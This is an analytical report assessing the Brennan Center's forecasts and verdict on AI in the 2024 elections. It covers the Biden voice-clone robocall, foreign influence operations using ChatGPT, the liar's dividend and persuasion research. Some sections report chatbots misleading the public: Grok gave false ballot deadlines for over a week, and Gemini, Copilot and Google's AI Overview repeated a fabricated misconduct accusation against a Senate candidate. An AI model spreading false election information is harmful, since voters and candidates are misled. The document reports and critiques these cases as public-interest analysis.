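# The Brennan Center for Justice on What AI Did in the 2024 Elections

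## What the Brennan Center warned of before 2024 and what it concluded afterwards

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. The family and former law clerks of the Supreme Court justice William J. Brennan Jr. founded it in 1995. It calls itself nonpartisan, though its positions are mostly liberal, such as opposing voter ID laws and favouring public funding of elections. Its staff research problems, propose laws to address them, and press Congress, state legislatures and the courts to act. Lawrence Norden, who heads its elections and government program, has written or co-written much of its work on AI. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer in the same program, co-wrote its first long analysis of the risks in 2023 and was lead author of its main policy report in 2025.

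Between 2023 and the autumn of 2024, the Center published several warnings about what AI might do to the coming elections. In early 2025 it concluded that the worst had not happened, but that AI had played a real part in the elections and its role would grow.

The warnings concerned generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that falsely depicts a person or event. The chatbots at issue are programs that answer questions in conversation using large language models, which learn from vast quantities of web text how people use words. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology popular, on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after that year's midterm elections. The 2024 campaign was therefore the first national one in which almost anyone could clone a voice or generate a lifelike photograph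 for little or no money.

### The warnings

Panditharatne and a co-author made the general case in 2023, in the Brennan Center's *How AI Puts Elections at Risk*. They began with a video that drew thousands of views just before Chicago's mayoral primary that February, in which a voice like candidate Paul Vallas's shrugged off police killings. It was probably an AI fabrication. They warned that in 2024 deepfakes could set off more scandals over things that never happened. Operators could post millions of machine-written messages to make a fringe claim look like common opinion. Chatbots could tailor their arguments to each voter and adjust them during the conversation. Foreign influence operations (covert, organised efforts to sway opinion in another country) could become far cheaper. Russian state-affiliated groups had employed hundreds of people on the 2016 race, with a budget of more than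 a million dollars a month, and a similar effort could now run with a fraction of the staff.

The Brennan Center thought elections were unusually exposed because language models learn from the web, which is full of false stories about American voting. The same stories recur from one election to the next, such as claims that the machines are insecure or that someone threw away mail ballots, so a model has plenty of examples to imitate.

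Norden and his colleague Gowri Ramachandran turned to computer security that October, in the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023). Their main worry was phishing, fraudulent messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening malicious software. Russian military intelligence had sent such emails to 122 local election officials around the 2016 vote. A language model does most of the work of writing them, without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away. Norden and Ramachandran also warned of malware that rewrites its own code, copies of official election websites, and thousands of differently worded public-records requests that would tie up small offices. Nearly half of American election offices have at most one full-time employee.

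The security experts whom Norden and Ramachandran interviewed for the same brief thought that election offices could counter the risks in 2024 with measures they already knew, such as paper ballots and audits of the count. David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered whether all the talk of AI's power was feeding paranoia about elections.

In *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to senators in November 2023, Norden (2023) called the new tools "poised to disrupt and damage the information landscape surrounding elections". He added two dangers that had less to do with deepfakes. Activists could use AI to compare voter rolls with poor-quality databases and challenge people's registrations en masse. Bots could also flood government agencies with fake public comments, as older software had done in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received millions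 of them. Borrowing a phrase from the security writer Bruce Schneier, Norden described all of these as existing threats whose speed, scale, scope and sophistication AI would increase.

The Brennan Center gave its most detailed account of the worst case in April 2024, three months after a robocall in New Hampshire imitated President Biden's voice. In *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), Panditharatne imagined fake audio and video, on or before Election Day, of emergencies at polling places, damaged ballot drop boxes, and officials turning voters away. She also imagined chatbots spreading false voting times and places. She wrote, too, about EagleAI, a tool that matches voter rolls against public records, flags registrations as suspicious and prepares a challenge form in a few clicks. This concern was plausible, because a handful of activists in Georgia had challenged close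 to 100,000 registrations with cruder methods before the 2022 election.

Panditharatne argued that a tiny persuasive effect might matter when multiplied by millions of voters. She did not expect AI to overcome partisanship or people's habit of believing what suits them, and she noted little evidence that past foreign operations had changed the result of an American election.

A month later the Center published practical advice in *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024). It drew on a two-day exercise that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held with the Center and two partner organisations in December 2023. People from 14 of the state's 15 counties took part, most of them in teams that ran imaginary counties. Each team's budget was too small to buy every protection on offer. A team that bought anti-phishing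 training, for example, did not have to face the phishing attack. The organisers sent AI-written emails that seemed to come from the state's election security office and asked for passwords. They played a recording in which a clone of a state official's voice ordered polling places to stay open, citing a court order that did not exist. They also circulated fake photographs of an election official involved in a crime.

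The participants mostly did not learn which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then many of them were asking callers for credentials and checking claims in group chats with the secretary of state's office. The organisers had used only free or cheap tools that needed no special skill. This is decent evidence that such attacks were easy to mount and that officials become suspicious quickly with a little practice, but it does not show whether a real adversary would bother. Elizabeth Howard, a co-author of the guide, also presented its example of a deepfaked election official to California lawmakers, as her slides in *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* show.

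Nearly all of these warnings are about what could happen, which makes them hard to refute. A year without a fake polling-place emergency does not prove that one was impossible. A few forecasts were firmer. Norden and Ramachandran wrote that election officials and vendors would receive more phishing emails than before, and Panditharatne thought imitations of the New Hampshire robocall "almost certain" in future elections.

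In October 2024, the Brennan Center and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics held a public discussion titled *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?* Norden and Fontes sat on the panel with Shannon Bond, who covers disinformation for NPR, and Vivian Schiller of Aspen Digital. The political scientist Joshua Tucker moderated. The organisers' interim answer was mostly no. They had seen no flood of deepfakes, and people had quickly spotted and debunked most of the fakes.

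The Brennan Center added that the warnings had perhaps worked. This explanation suits an organisation that issued warnings, but it may still be right, since officials had prepared and reporters had told the public to be sceptical. But it is a guess without a record of attempted attacks that failed because somebody was ready for them.

### The verdict of early 2025

After the election, the Brennan Center gave its conclusions in a short analysis, *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections*, and in the introduction to a long policy report, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 13 February 2025). The two agree, and together they make four claims, which are best considered separately because the support for each is different.

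The worst cases did not occur. Panditharatne and colleagues asked whether the fears and promises had been overhyped and answered "Yes and no." They wrote that it would be a stretch to say AI had transformed the election for better or worse. In the shorter piece, the Brennan Center gave two examples of a worst case: large-scale disinformation campaigns and attacks on election infrastructure. These are broader than the scenarios Panditharatne had described in April 2024, and neither text reviews her list item by item.

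In its shorter analysis, the Brennan Center reported that no one had identified a direct, quantifiable effect of AI on the results of the 2024 American election, India's 2024 election or Brazil's 2022 election. This claim, which appears only in that analysis, is weaker than saying there was no effect.

Many people still used AI. Panditharatne and colleagues listed foreign adversaries who filled copycat news sites with stories that appeared to be machine-written, campaigns that put deepfakes of politicians into misleading advertisements, and activists who used AI to challenge voters' registrations. They also listed harmless uses by candidates, who translated leaflets and made memes, and by election officials, who tried AI for drafting social media posts and telling voters where to vote. As far as the Center could see, none of these groups had radically changed how it worked.

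Panditharatne and colleagues predicted that AI's effects on elections would grow, reasoning that 2024 had been a trial run with a new technology. They compared elections to business, where forecasters did not expect most American companies to adopt AI widely until the second half of the decade. The comparison is weak, since a propagandist can adopt a tool much faster than a corporation can. Even without it, cheaper and better tools are reason enough to expect more use. More use would not necessarily mean more effect on voters, but the Center tended not to distinguish the two.

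Set beside the earlier predictions, the verdict looks like this:

| What the Center had said might happen | What it reported in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| A flood of deepfakes | No flood, though AI images of both presidential nominees circulated widely |
| Disinformation on a mass scale | Did not come to pass |
| Chatbots that work on voters one by one | Still a danger for the future |
| Fakes that keep people from voting | The New Hampshire robocall; no faked emergency at a polling place |
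| Mass challenges to voter registrations | Activists used at least one AI-assisted tool, EagleAI; no count of challenges or of voters affected |
| Cyberattacks on election infrastructure | Did not come to pass |
| Impersonated officials and copied election websites | Still a danger for the future; no case from 2024 |
| Cheaper foreign influence operations | Foreign groups used AI for fake news sites and videos; no estimate of cost or reach |

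The firmest forecast, that phishing would increase, was not properly checked. In their chapter on election security, Panditharatne and colleagues noted that Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese operations had been testing language models for phishing, but they gave no figures for the phishing that reached election offices in 2024.

### What the verdict rests on

The Center's staff drew their conclusions from incidents reported in news stories, company disclosures and the publications of other institutes. The notes to the 2025 introduction show how uneven this evidence was. Panditharatne and colleagues cited an NBC News article from August 2023 for the statement that activists used AI to support voter suppression in 2024. They cited five pieces for the statement that the worst cases did not happen, but four of these came out before polling day, and one of those was an argument that AI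 could still wreck the election. The earlier pieces are presumably there to document the fears, which leaves only one article about the completed election, published by Fast Company in December 2024.

None of this makes the claim wrong. A successful AI-assisted attack on vote counting, or a fake that emptied polling places across a city, would have been very hard to miss, so a search of the news is a reasonable test for events of that size. It is a poor test for small effects, because finding those requires knowing how many voters saw a fake (exposure) and how many of them changed their minds or stayed at home because of it (persuasion). If a million people see a video and one in a thousand votes differently because of it, a thousand votes change. That can decide a close local race without reporters noticing the video's effect.

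The Center measured neither quantity. It did have some data about vendors. In a survey in early 2024, more than one in ten local election officials told it that vendors had already approached them with products advertised as using AI. By 2026 the Center had begun to test AI systems directly. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Norden told Hendrix (2026) how his team had posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and questioned the major chatbots. Such tests record what the chatbots produce, but how many voters read it and what they make of it is still unknown.

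In its report on 2024, the Center also asked lawmakers for new rules, so it had a strong incentive to find that AI had done great damage that year. Its admission that the worst had not happened deserves some credit because it weakened the case for those rules. The forecast of growing harm served the Center's interests, so it needs more support than the Center gave it.

The Brennan Center was careful in its claims about election results but less careful about public trust. It wrote that misuse of AI tools "is eroding public trust in elections", but gave no survey figures and, a few paragraphs later, called such effects difficult to measure. Part of its reasoning was the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake because fakes are known to exist. This could do harm without a single successful deepfake, so an election night without disruptive deepfakes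 does not count against the idea, though whether the Center had good evidence of it in 2024 is a separate question.

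## The New Hampshire robocall, Grok's false deadlines and foreign fabrications

The Brennan Center bases its conclusion about 2024 on a few incidents. Court files and a federal investigation describe one of them, the New Hampshire robocall, almost minute by minute. The evidence for the others is much less complete, and the Center appears to have blamed Russia for a video made by an American.

### The robocall

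On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received an automated call that sounded like President Biden. It told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Prosecutors later argued that this implied people could not vote in both elections, when in fact they could.

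Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, was behind the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed his weekend from emails, texts and company records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. The magician ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions at 10:13. He charged $150, which Kramer's father paid. The magician said the audio had taken 20 minutes and cost him $1 to make, as Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

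The rest of the scheme needed no AI. Kramer gave a calling firm a list of Democratic voters and told it to display a false number on their phones, a trick known as spoofing. He had found the number in campaign finance filings. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping run the write-in campaign for Biden, who had not put himself on the ballot. The firm placed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 p.m.

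The borrowed number exposed the scheme almost at once, because the recording told people to call it if they wanted no more calls. The first confused recipient did so at about 6:17. By eight o'clock the former chair had received ten more calls and had to leave a restaurant to deal with them. The state attorney general's office had a complaint the next morning, and the press was already covering the story. Investigators then traced the calls back through several companies. Lingo Telecom, which had put many of the calls on the network, named its customer, and that customer named the calling firm that worked for Kramer. On 23 February the magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him, and Kramer confessed three days later.

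Kramer has always said that he meant the call as a warning about AI. He told the jury at his trial that it was to be his "one good deed this year". His behaviour at the time does not fit this explanation well. He texted the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", asked him to delete their emails, and kept quiet for a month. He had also done work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer said he had acted alone.

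The FCC responded quickly, ruling on 8 February that AI-generated voices count as "artificial or prerecorded" voices under an existing law on telephone calls. Such calls remain legal, the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), though Tuquero, like many others, called the ruling a ban. The calls must follow the same restrictions as other recorded calls, including that callers identify themselves.

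In September 2024, the FCC imposed a $6 million fine for the false caller ID, not the fake voice. A human impressionist reading the same script from the same false number would have broken the same law. The FCC started from $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was egregious, and multiplied that by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. Lingo settled for $1 million.

In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced that Kramer faced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 people who had received the call. The cases, spread over four counties, ended up in a single trial on 11 counts of each kind, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The jury acquitted him of all 22 counts on 13 June 2025.

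Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*, explained that the defence had relied heavily on the odd status of that primary. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar and did not approve the January vote. Kramer's lawyers called it a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. They also argued that Biden was not a declared candidate there and that the recording never gave his name. An acquittal on such arguments is weak evidence that a jury would excuse the same call before an ordinary election.

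Kramer did lose a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters. The companies that carried the calls settled, but Kramer did not answer the suit, so a magistrate judge recommended in October that the plaintiffs win by default on all four counts (U.S. District Court, 2025). The court's final judgment permanently barred Kramer from similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. It also ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500. Kramer said he would pay neither this nor the FCC's fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

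Despite the investigations, nobody established how many voters the calls kept at home. The FCC did not have to, because the spoofing law requires intent to deceive or harm, not success in doing so. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. That is a poor argument, since a candidate can win easily even if some of his supporters stay away. The number of calls is better evidence, because even if one in ten had kept a voter at home, the total would have been under a thousand, in a race that was not close.

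### Grok and the ballot deadlines

After Biden withdrew from the race on 21 July 2024, many people wondered whether the Democrats could still put another candidate on the ballot. They could, because the party had not yet formally nominated him. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, wrongly told users that the ballot deadline had already passed in several states.

The Center's Alice Clapman described the episode that August in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024). Clapman cited a Washington Post report from three days earlier and an appeal from election officials in the affected states. The officials asked X to stop Grok from giving voters inaccurate information, and noted that other companies sent people with election questions to reliable sites such as CanIVote.org. Grok had repeated the false deadlines for more than a week before X corrected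 it. Clapman also acknowledged that other chatbots had given wrong answers about how and when to vote.

By early 2025 the Brennan Center's description had become much less accurate. In its short analysis of the election, the Center referred to "misinformation campaigns orchestrated by chatbots" and gave Grok as the example. A campaign needs somebody who wants to deceive people, and Clapman had reported no such intent, only that users asked a question and got a wrong answer.

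Kramer's robocall was a single recording, so once a few people had reported it, journalists could tell everyone else to ignore it. A chatbot words its answer differently for each person in a private conversation, so an error can continue until somebody who knows the right answer happens to see it. People who ask a chatbot for information also have less reason to be suspicious than people who get an unexpected call from the president. But the company that runs a chatbot can correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with a video that thousands of people have already copied. Laws against impersonation do little about chatbot errors, because they don't involve impersonating anyone.

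This mistake probably did little damage. It concerned whether Kamala Harris could appear on the ballot, not voters' deadlines, so believing it would not have made anyone miss a chance to register or vote. It may have made her candidacy look illegitimate to some people. The Center gave no figure for how many users saw the answer, and Harris did appear on the ballot. Giving the wrong election date with equal confidence would be much more serious.

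### Russian operations in 2024

Foreign governments did use generative AI in 2024, but often for minor parts of operations that would have worked without it. In September the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains from Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation that copied the look of real news sites, including the Washington Post's. The operation used AI mainly in advertising. In *Apocalypse later?*, an Atlantic Council analysis, Jackson and Conroy (2024) noted that AI-made social media ads promoted some of the sites. They also found signs of machine-written text in the material behind one of that month's indictments, where operators had accidentally left chatbot prompts in the copy. Doppelganger's deception depended on a stolen logo and a web address that looked right. Microsoft's analysts had observed in August that many groups were going back to such methods after experimenting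 with AI.

The Center's account of the Russian videos is less reliable. It wrote that Russian operatives had made deepfakes of Harris, "including a widely circulated video" of inflammatory remarks that Musk shared on X. The video that fits this description is one Musk reposted in late July 2024, in which a clone of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". It was made by an American, Christopher Kohls, who posts on YouTube as Mr Reagan. Kohls had labelled it a parody, but Musk left out the label when he reposted it. Kohls later sued California over laws that threatened to restrict such videos.

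This error matters because it changes what the video is evidence of. The video belongs in an account of 2024 because it was a real case of AI-made political audio reaching a huge audience. But it is evidence about domestic satire and what happens when a famous person removes a label, not evidence that Russian deepfakes of Harris spread widely.

One Russian video about Harris that attracted attention used no AI. In it, a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Tuquero reported that the story was invented and that analysts had traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russian network that specialises in fake witnesses and whistleblowers. American intelligence agencies found that such operations used actors in staged scenes more often than AI.

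A video falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, of assault is harder to classify. The Center attributed it to a former Florida deputy sheriff who had moved to Russia and collaborated on such fabrications. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes the false accusation to Storm-1516. Both may be right, since the former deputy did not work alone. Neither account establishes whether the accuser in the video was an actor or a deepfake. The Center called the video "fabricated", which could mean either, and Storm-1516 has used both. The accusation is good evidence of Russian interference, but it should not count as an example of AI's influence until somebody establishes how the video was made.

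In late September 2024, the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracks foreign influence operations, said that AI had not "revolutionized" them. The center argued that for AI-generated content to become a real threat, a foreign government would have to get around the restrictions built into the tools, avoid detection, and get the content to the right audience. AI makes content cheaper to produce but does much less to help it reach readers.

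OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the next month. It had found and banned several influence operations that used its models, usually for one step in a longer process, such as illustrating posts. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said the company had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in the operations' ability to build audiences, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes*. The case that spread furthest was a hoax about AI, a post that seemed to show that Russian trolls had forgotten to pay for their ChatGPT account. OpenAI's models had not written it.

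OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, and it would prefer to report that they did little harm. Its finding deserves more weight because the intelligence agencies, which had other sources and no product to defend, broadly agreed. Both were judging whether AI had made foreign propagandists much better at their work, and in the autumn of 2024 it apparently had not. They did not measure its effect on votes.

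### Foreign operations in 2026

The Center returned to the subject before the 2026 midterms with *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), which draws on threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors. Tisler presented it as a glimpse of foreign adversaries' changing tactics. Threat reports are the best public evidence of these tactics, but they cover only operations that someone detected.

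OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed on 8 October and described a Russian operation and an Iranian one, both hidden behind seemingly independent people or institutions. The Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora there, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for forged "leaked" documents and for the scripts of audio recordings, some of which spread far enough to draw official denials. They mainly targeted Ukraine's reputation, but also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

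The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names, counting reprints, in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read.

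*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), written for the Center, cited this as an attempt to place "almost 100 fabricated news stories". The bylines were certainly fabricated, but Antoniuk's account does not suggest that the contents of every article were false. The success with editors is still worrying because it lets a propagandist with no audience reach a publication's readers, which partly solves the distribution problem that had held such operations back in 2024. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before generative AI, with some of the work made easier. Neither was chiefly an attempt to sway the midterms.

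On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Researchers thought AI had probably generated it, and the network analysis company Graphika was among those who traced it to Storm-1516. The video drew more than 850,000 views on its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

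Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it, according to tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did the same and cited pages that did not mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that when a claim is new, a chatbot that searches the web finds mostly the claim itself, because nobody has yet published a reliable rebuttal. She thought it was unclear whether Storm-1516 had planned this or simply benefited from it.

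The Talarico case combines the two problems the Center described separately in 2024, because a deliberately faked video led a chatbot to make an unintentional error. The case is stronger evidence for the Center's forecast of a growing threat than any of the Russian examples it gave for 2024. No one knows how many Texans the video or the chatbots persuaded.

Exposing such operations may also have become harder. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening before the midterms. Before the 2024 election, federal agencies seized the Doppelganger domains and publicly identified several Russian fakes. Private researchers can do some of this work, but they cannot seize a domain or intercept a foreign government's messages.

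### India and Brazil

The Center's retrospective gave only two examples from the rest of the world. In one, deepfakes of celebrities criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and endorsing the opposition went viral on WhatsApp and YouTube during India's 2024 general election. The Center did not name the celebrities, identify who made the clips, or say how many views they received. Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in that election, though he stayed in office with the help of allies. The Center's account gives no evidence that the clips affected the result.

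The Brazilian example, in which deepfakes and bots spread false political stories on WhatsApp and elsewhere, comes from the October 2022 presidential election, a month before ChatGPT's release. Some voice and face cloning was already possible, but the example is not evidence of what happened once the new tools were widely available. Bots that repost messages also do not need generative AI.

The Center could have chosen better foreign examples. Investigators in Ghana found 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party and smear the opposition leader before the 2024 election, according to the University at Buffalo. In France, deepfake videos before that year's legislative vote included an altered France24 broadcast about a supposed Ukrainian plot to kill President Macron. Jackson and Conroy mentioned synthetic sexual images of women standing for office in Bangladesh, a harm that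 the Center's account of foreign elections leaves out. These cases do not establish an effect on any result either. But more than half of humanity lived in countries that held elections in 2024, and the Center's statement that nobody had found a measurable effect would be more convincing if the Center had examined more of those elections.

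## Real evidence dismissed as fake, and the dispute over lasting harm

A fake usually does harm only if it fools someone, but a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake as long as people know that fakes exist. This second harm, called the liar's dividend, is partly why the Brennan Center could argue that AI was damaging American elections in a year when few deepfakes had fooled people for long.

### How the liar's dividend works

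The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article about what convincing forgeries would do to privacy, democracy and national security. Once people know that software can imitate anyone's face or voice, a politician embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it fake. Some people who would once have treated the recording as proof then suspend judgement, and the politician escapes part of the blame. The politician only has to raise doubt about the recording, not convince anyone that it is a deepfake.

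The Center issued public warnings about deepfakes, but such warnings also help liars dismiss real evidence as fake. Josh Goldstein and Andrew Lohn made this point in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024), an essay that the Center published two days after the Biden robocall. They cited a YouGov survey from August 2023 in which 85 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes.

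Goldstein and Lohn asked what a politician could expect to gain or lose by falsely calling a real recording fake. The politician can deny outright that the recording is real, hint that nobody can be sure any more, or leave the accusation to allies. The last two are presumably safer, because an outright denial looks very bad if someone later authenticates the recording.

They recommended a social norm against such lies, better public judgement of what is real, and provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where the file came from. They thought none of these would solve the problem, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the essay series with the Brennan Center. Provenance data, for instance, does not help verify a secret recording made on an old phone.

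### Two claims from 2024

In August 2024 Kamala Harris spoke to a large crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people saw the crowd, and journalists took their own pictures of it. A few days later Donald Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that nobody had been there and that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph. A viral post claimed that the photograph must be fake because the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it (Atlantic Council, 2024).

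The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* presents Trump's accusation as an example of the liar's dividend, but the accusation fits the idea badly. Trump was denying that his opponent was popular and accusing her of cheating, not explaining away something he had done in Detroit. It was also a poor lie, because so many witnesses could contradict it. No one knows how many of his supporters believed it, and his victory in November is not evidence either way.

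Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, is a much better example. In September 2024 CNN reported that he had written racist and sexually explicit comments on a pornography site's message board years earlier. CNN had matched the account's username, email address and biographical details to his. Robinson denied writing the comments and suggested that his enemies had used AI against him. Most of his senior campaign staff resigned within days, and he lost by nearly 15 points in a state that Trump won. He was already behind when the report came out, so it does not explain the whole defeat. His denial may have kept a few supporters, but not enough for him to win.

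In both cases, reporters could check the claim against other evidence. A single clip from an anonymous source would be harder to defend as genuine. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (May 2024) reports that experts often cannot agree whether a disputed recording is authentic and that detection software has proved unreliable.

The tactic is also older than ChatGPT. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed tapes of his insulting remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup. Nothing nearly as serious followed from Trump's or Robinson's claims.

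### What the experiments found

Nobody can observe how Robinson's campaign would have gone without his denial. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) avoids this problem with five online experiments on 15,287 American adults, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read a text, but in two of the experiments about half watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a statement, which the researchers had written, claiming that the story or video was fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and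 donate to the politician.

The two experiments that included video had the same design. The table gives the change in support compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Evidence of the scandal | The politician's claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
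| Text | Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can know what is true | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | Opponents are behind it | No significant effect | +0.14 |

Politicians gained support by falsely calling a written report misinformation. In the first experiment, 44 percent of the people who saw no response to the report said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 percent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. The difference matters less than it seems to, because people from the opposing party mostly moved from rejecting the politician strongly to rejecting them less strongly, which wins no votes. People from the politician's own party moved from neutral to supportive on average, which could matter more.

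Calling a video a deepfake worked in only one of four tests, in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggested that people find video harder to doubt, and they offered several explanations for the exception. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 percent to 8 percent. The experiment also took place just after the midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and it drew its participants from a different survey company. If growing familiarity with deepfakes was the reason, the finding that such claims usually fail against video was already becoming outdated before ChatGPT was released.

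Another experiment compared three responses to a written scandal. A claim of misinformation gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a serious problem for the theory, because politicians have always been able to deny things. The experiments show that lying about a scandal can increase a politician's support, but not that mentioning fakes makes the lie more effective. They did not test a plain denial against video, where a denial would be least believable and the existence of deepfakes should help most.

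The effect on belief was also uncertain. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had made the remark. About 44 percent of people who saw no response thought so, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a claim that it was misinformation. Earlier experiments asked a vaguer question and mostly found no change in belief.

Robinson's case involved written posts, the kind of evidence that was easiest to dismiss in the experiments. But the participants saw one story and one rebuttal, and no reporter responded to the rebuttal, while North Carolina's voters heard about the matching email address for weeks.

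### Why AI had no measurable effect on results

The liar's dividend is part of a larger argument that the Brennan Center made most directly in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The paper says no direct evidence shows that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election. It argues that democracy can suffer anyway, because people may stop trusting what they see and hear, and eventually elections themselves. It says AI is already doing this damage, and that the threat is therefore "far from overstated".

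Hardly anyone disputes the statement about results. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered the British, French or European elections it studied, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders concluded that the "death of truth" had not arrived, according to Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agreed that there had been no catastrophe but warned against mistaking this for stability, a position close to the Center's.

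Researchers disagree about why AI did not do more harm in the 2024 elections. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave some of the credit to AI companies and public policy. If Frazier is right, weaker safeguards could lead to more harm. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, argued instead that voters are hard to persuade by any means, in which case better fakes may not change much.

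They have a lot of evidence about persuasion. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Simon and Altay added that people have to see a fake before it can persuade them, and AI does not give them more time to look at things. False stories mostly reach people who already want them, and who have little need of a perfect deepfake because an old photograph with a misleading caption is enough for them.

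This is a strong case against the more sensational forecasts, but it has weaknesses. An average effect of zero across ordinary campaigns does not rule out that a single fake could affect a close race. Simon and Altay also acknowledged that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions considerably, at least when researchers pay them to take part. They were somewhat reassured that only 7 percent of people in a 2025 survey across many countries got news from AI. Chatbot use has grown since then. Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that about half of Americans used chatbots and one in four did so daily, though these figures include use for any purpose, not only news.

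Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, thought that neither side had enough data to be confident. They spent months building an archive of AI in American political communication and collected 71 examples. They asked political consultants to send in material, but few did, perhaps because voters dislike the technology. Google and Meta label political advertisements that contain AI material, but the labels were missing from the data that researchers can download, so the team had to check the advertisements one at a time for a small grey line of text.

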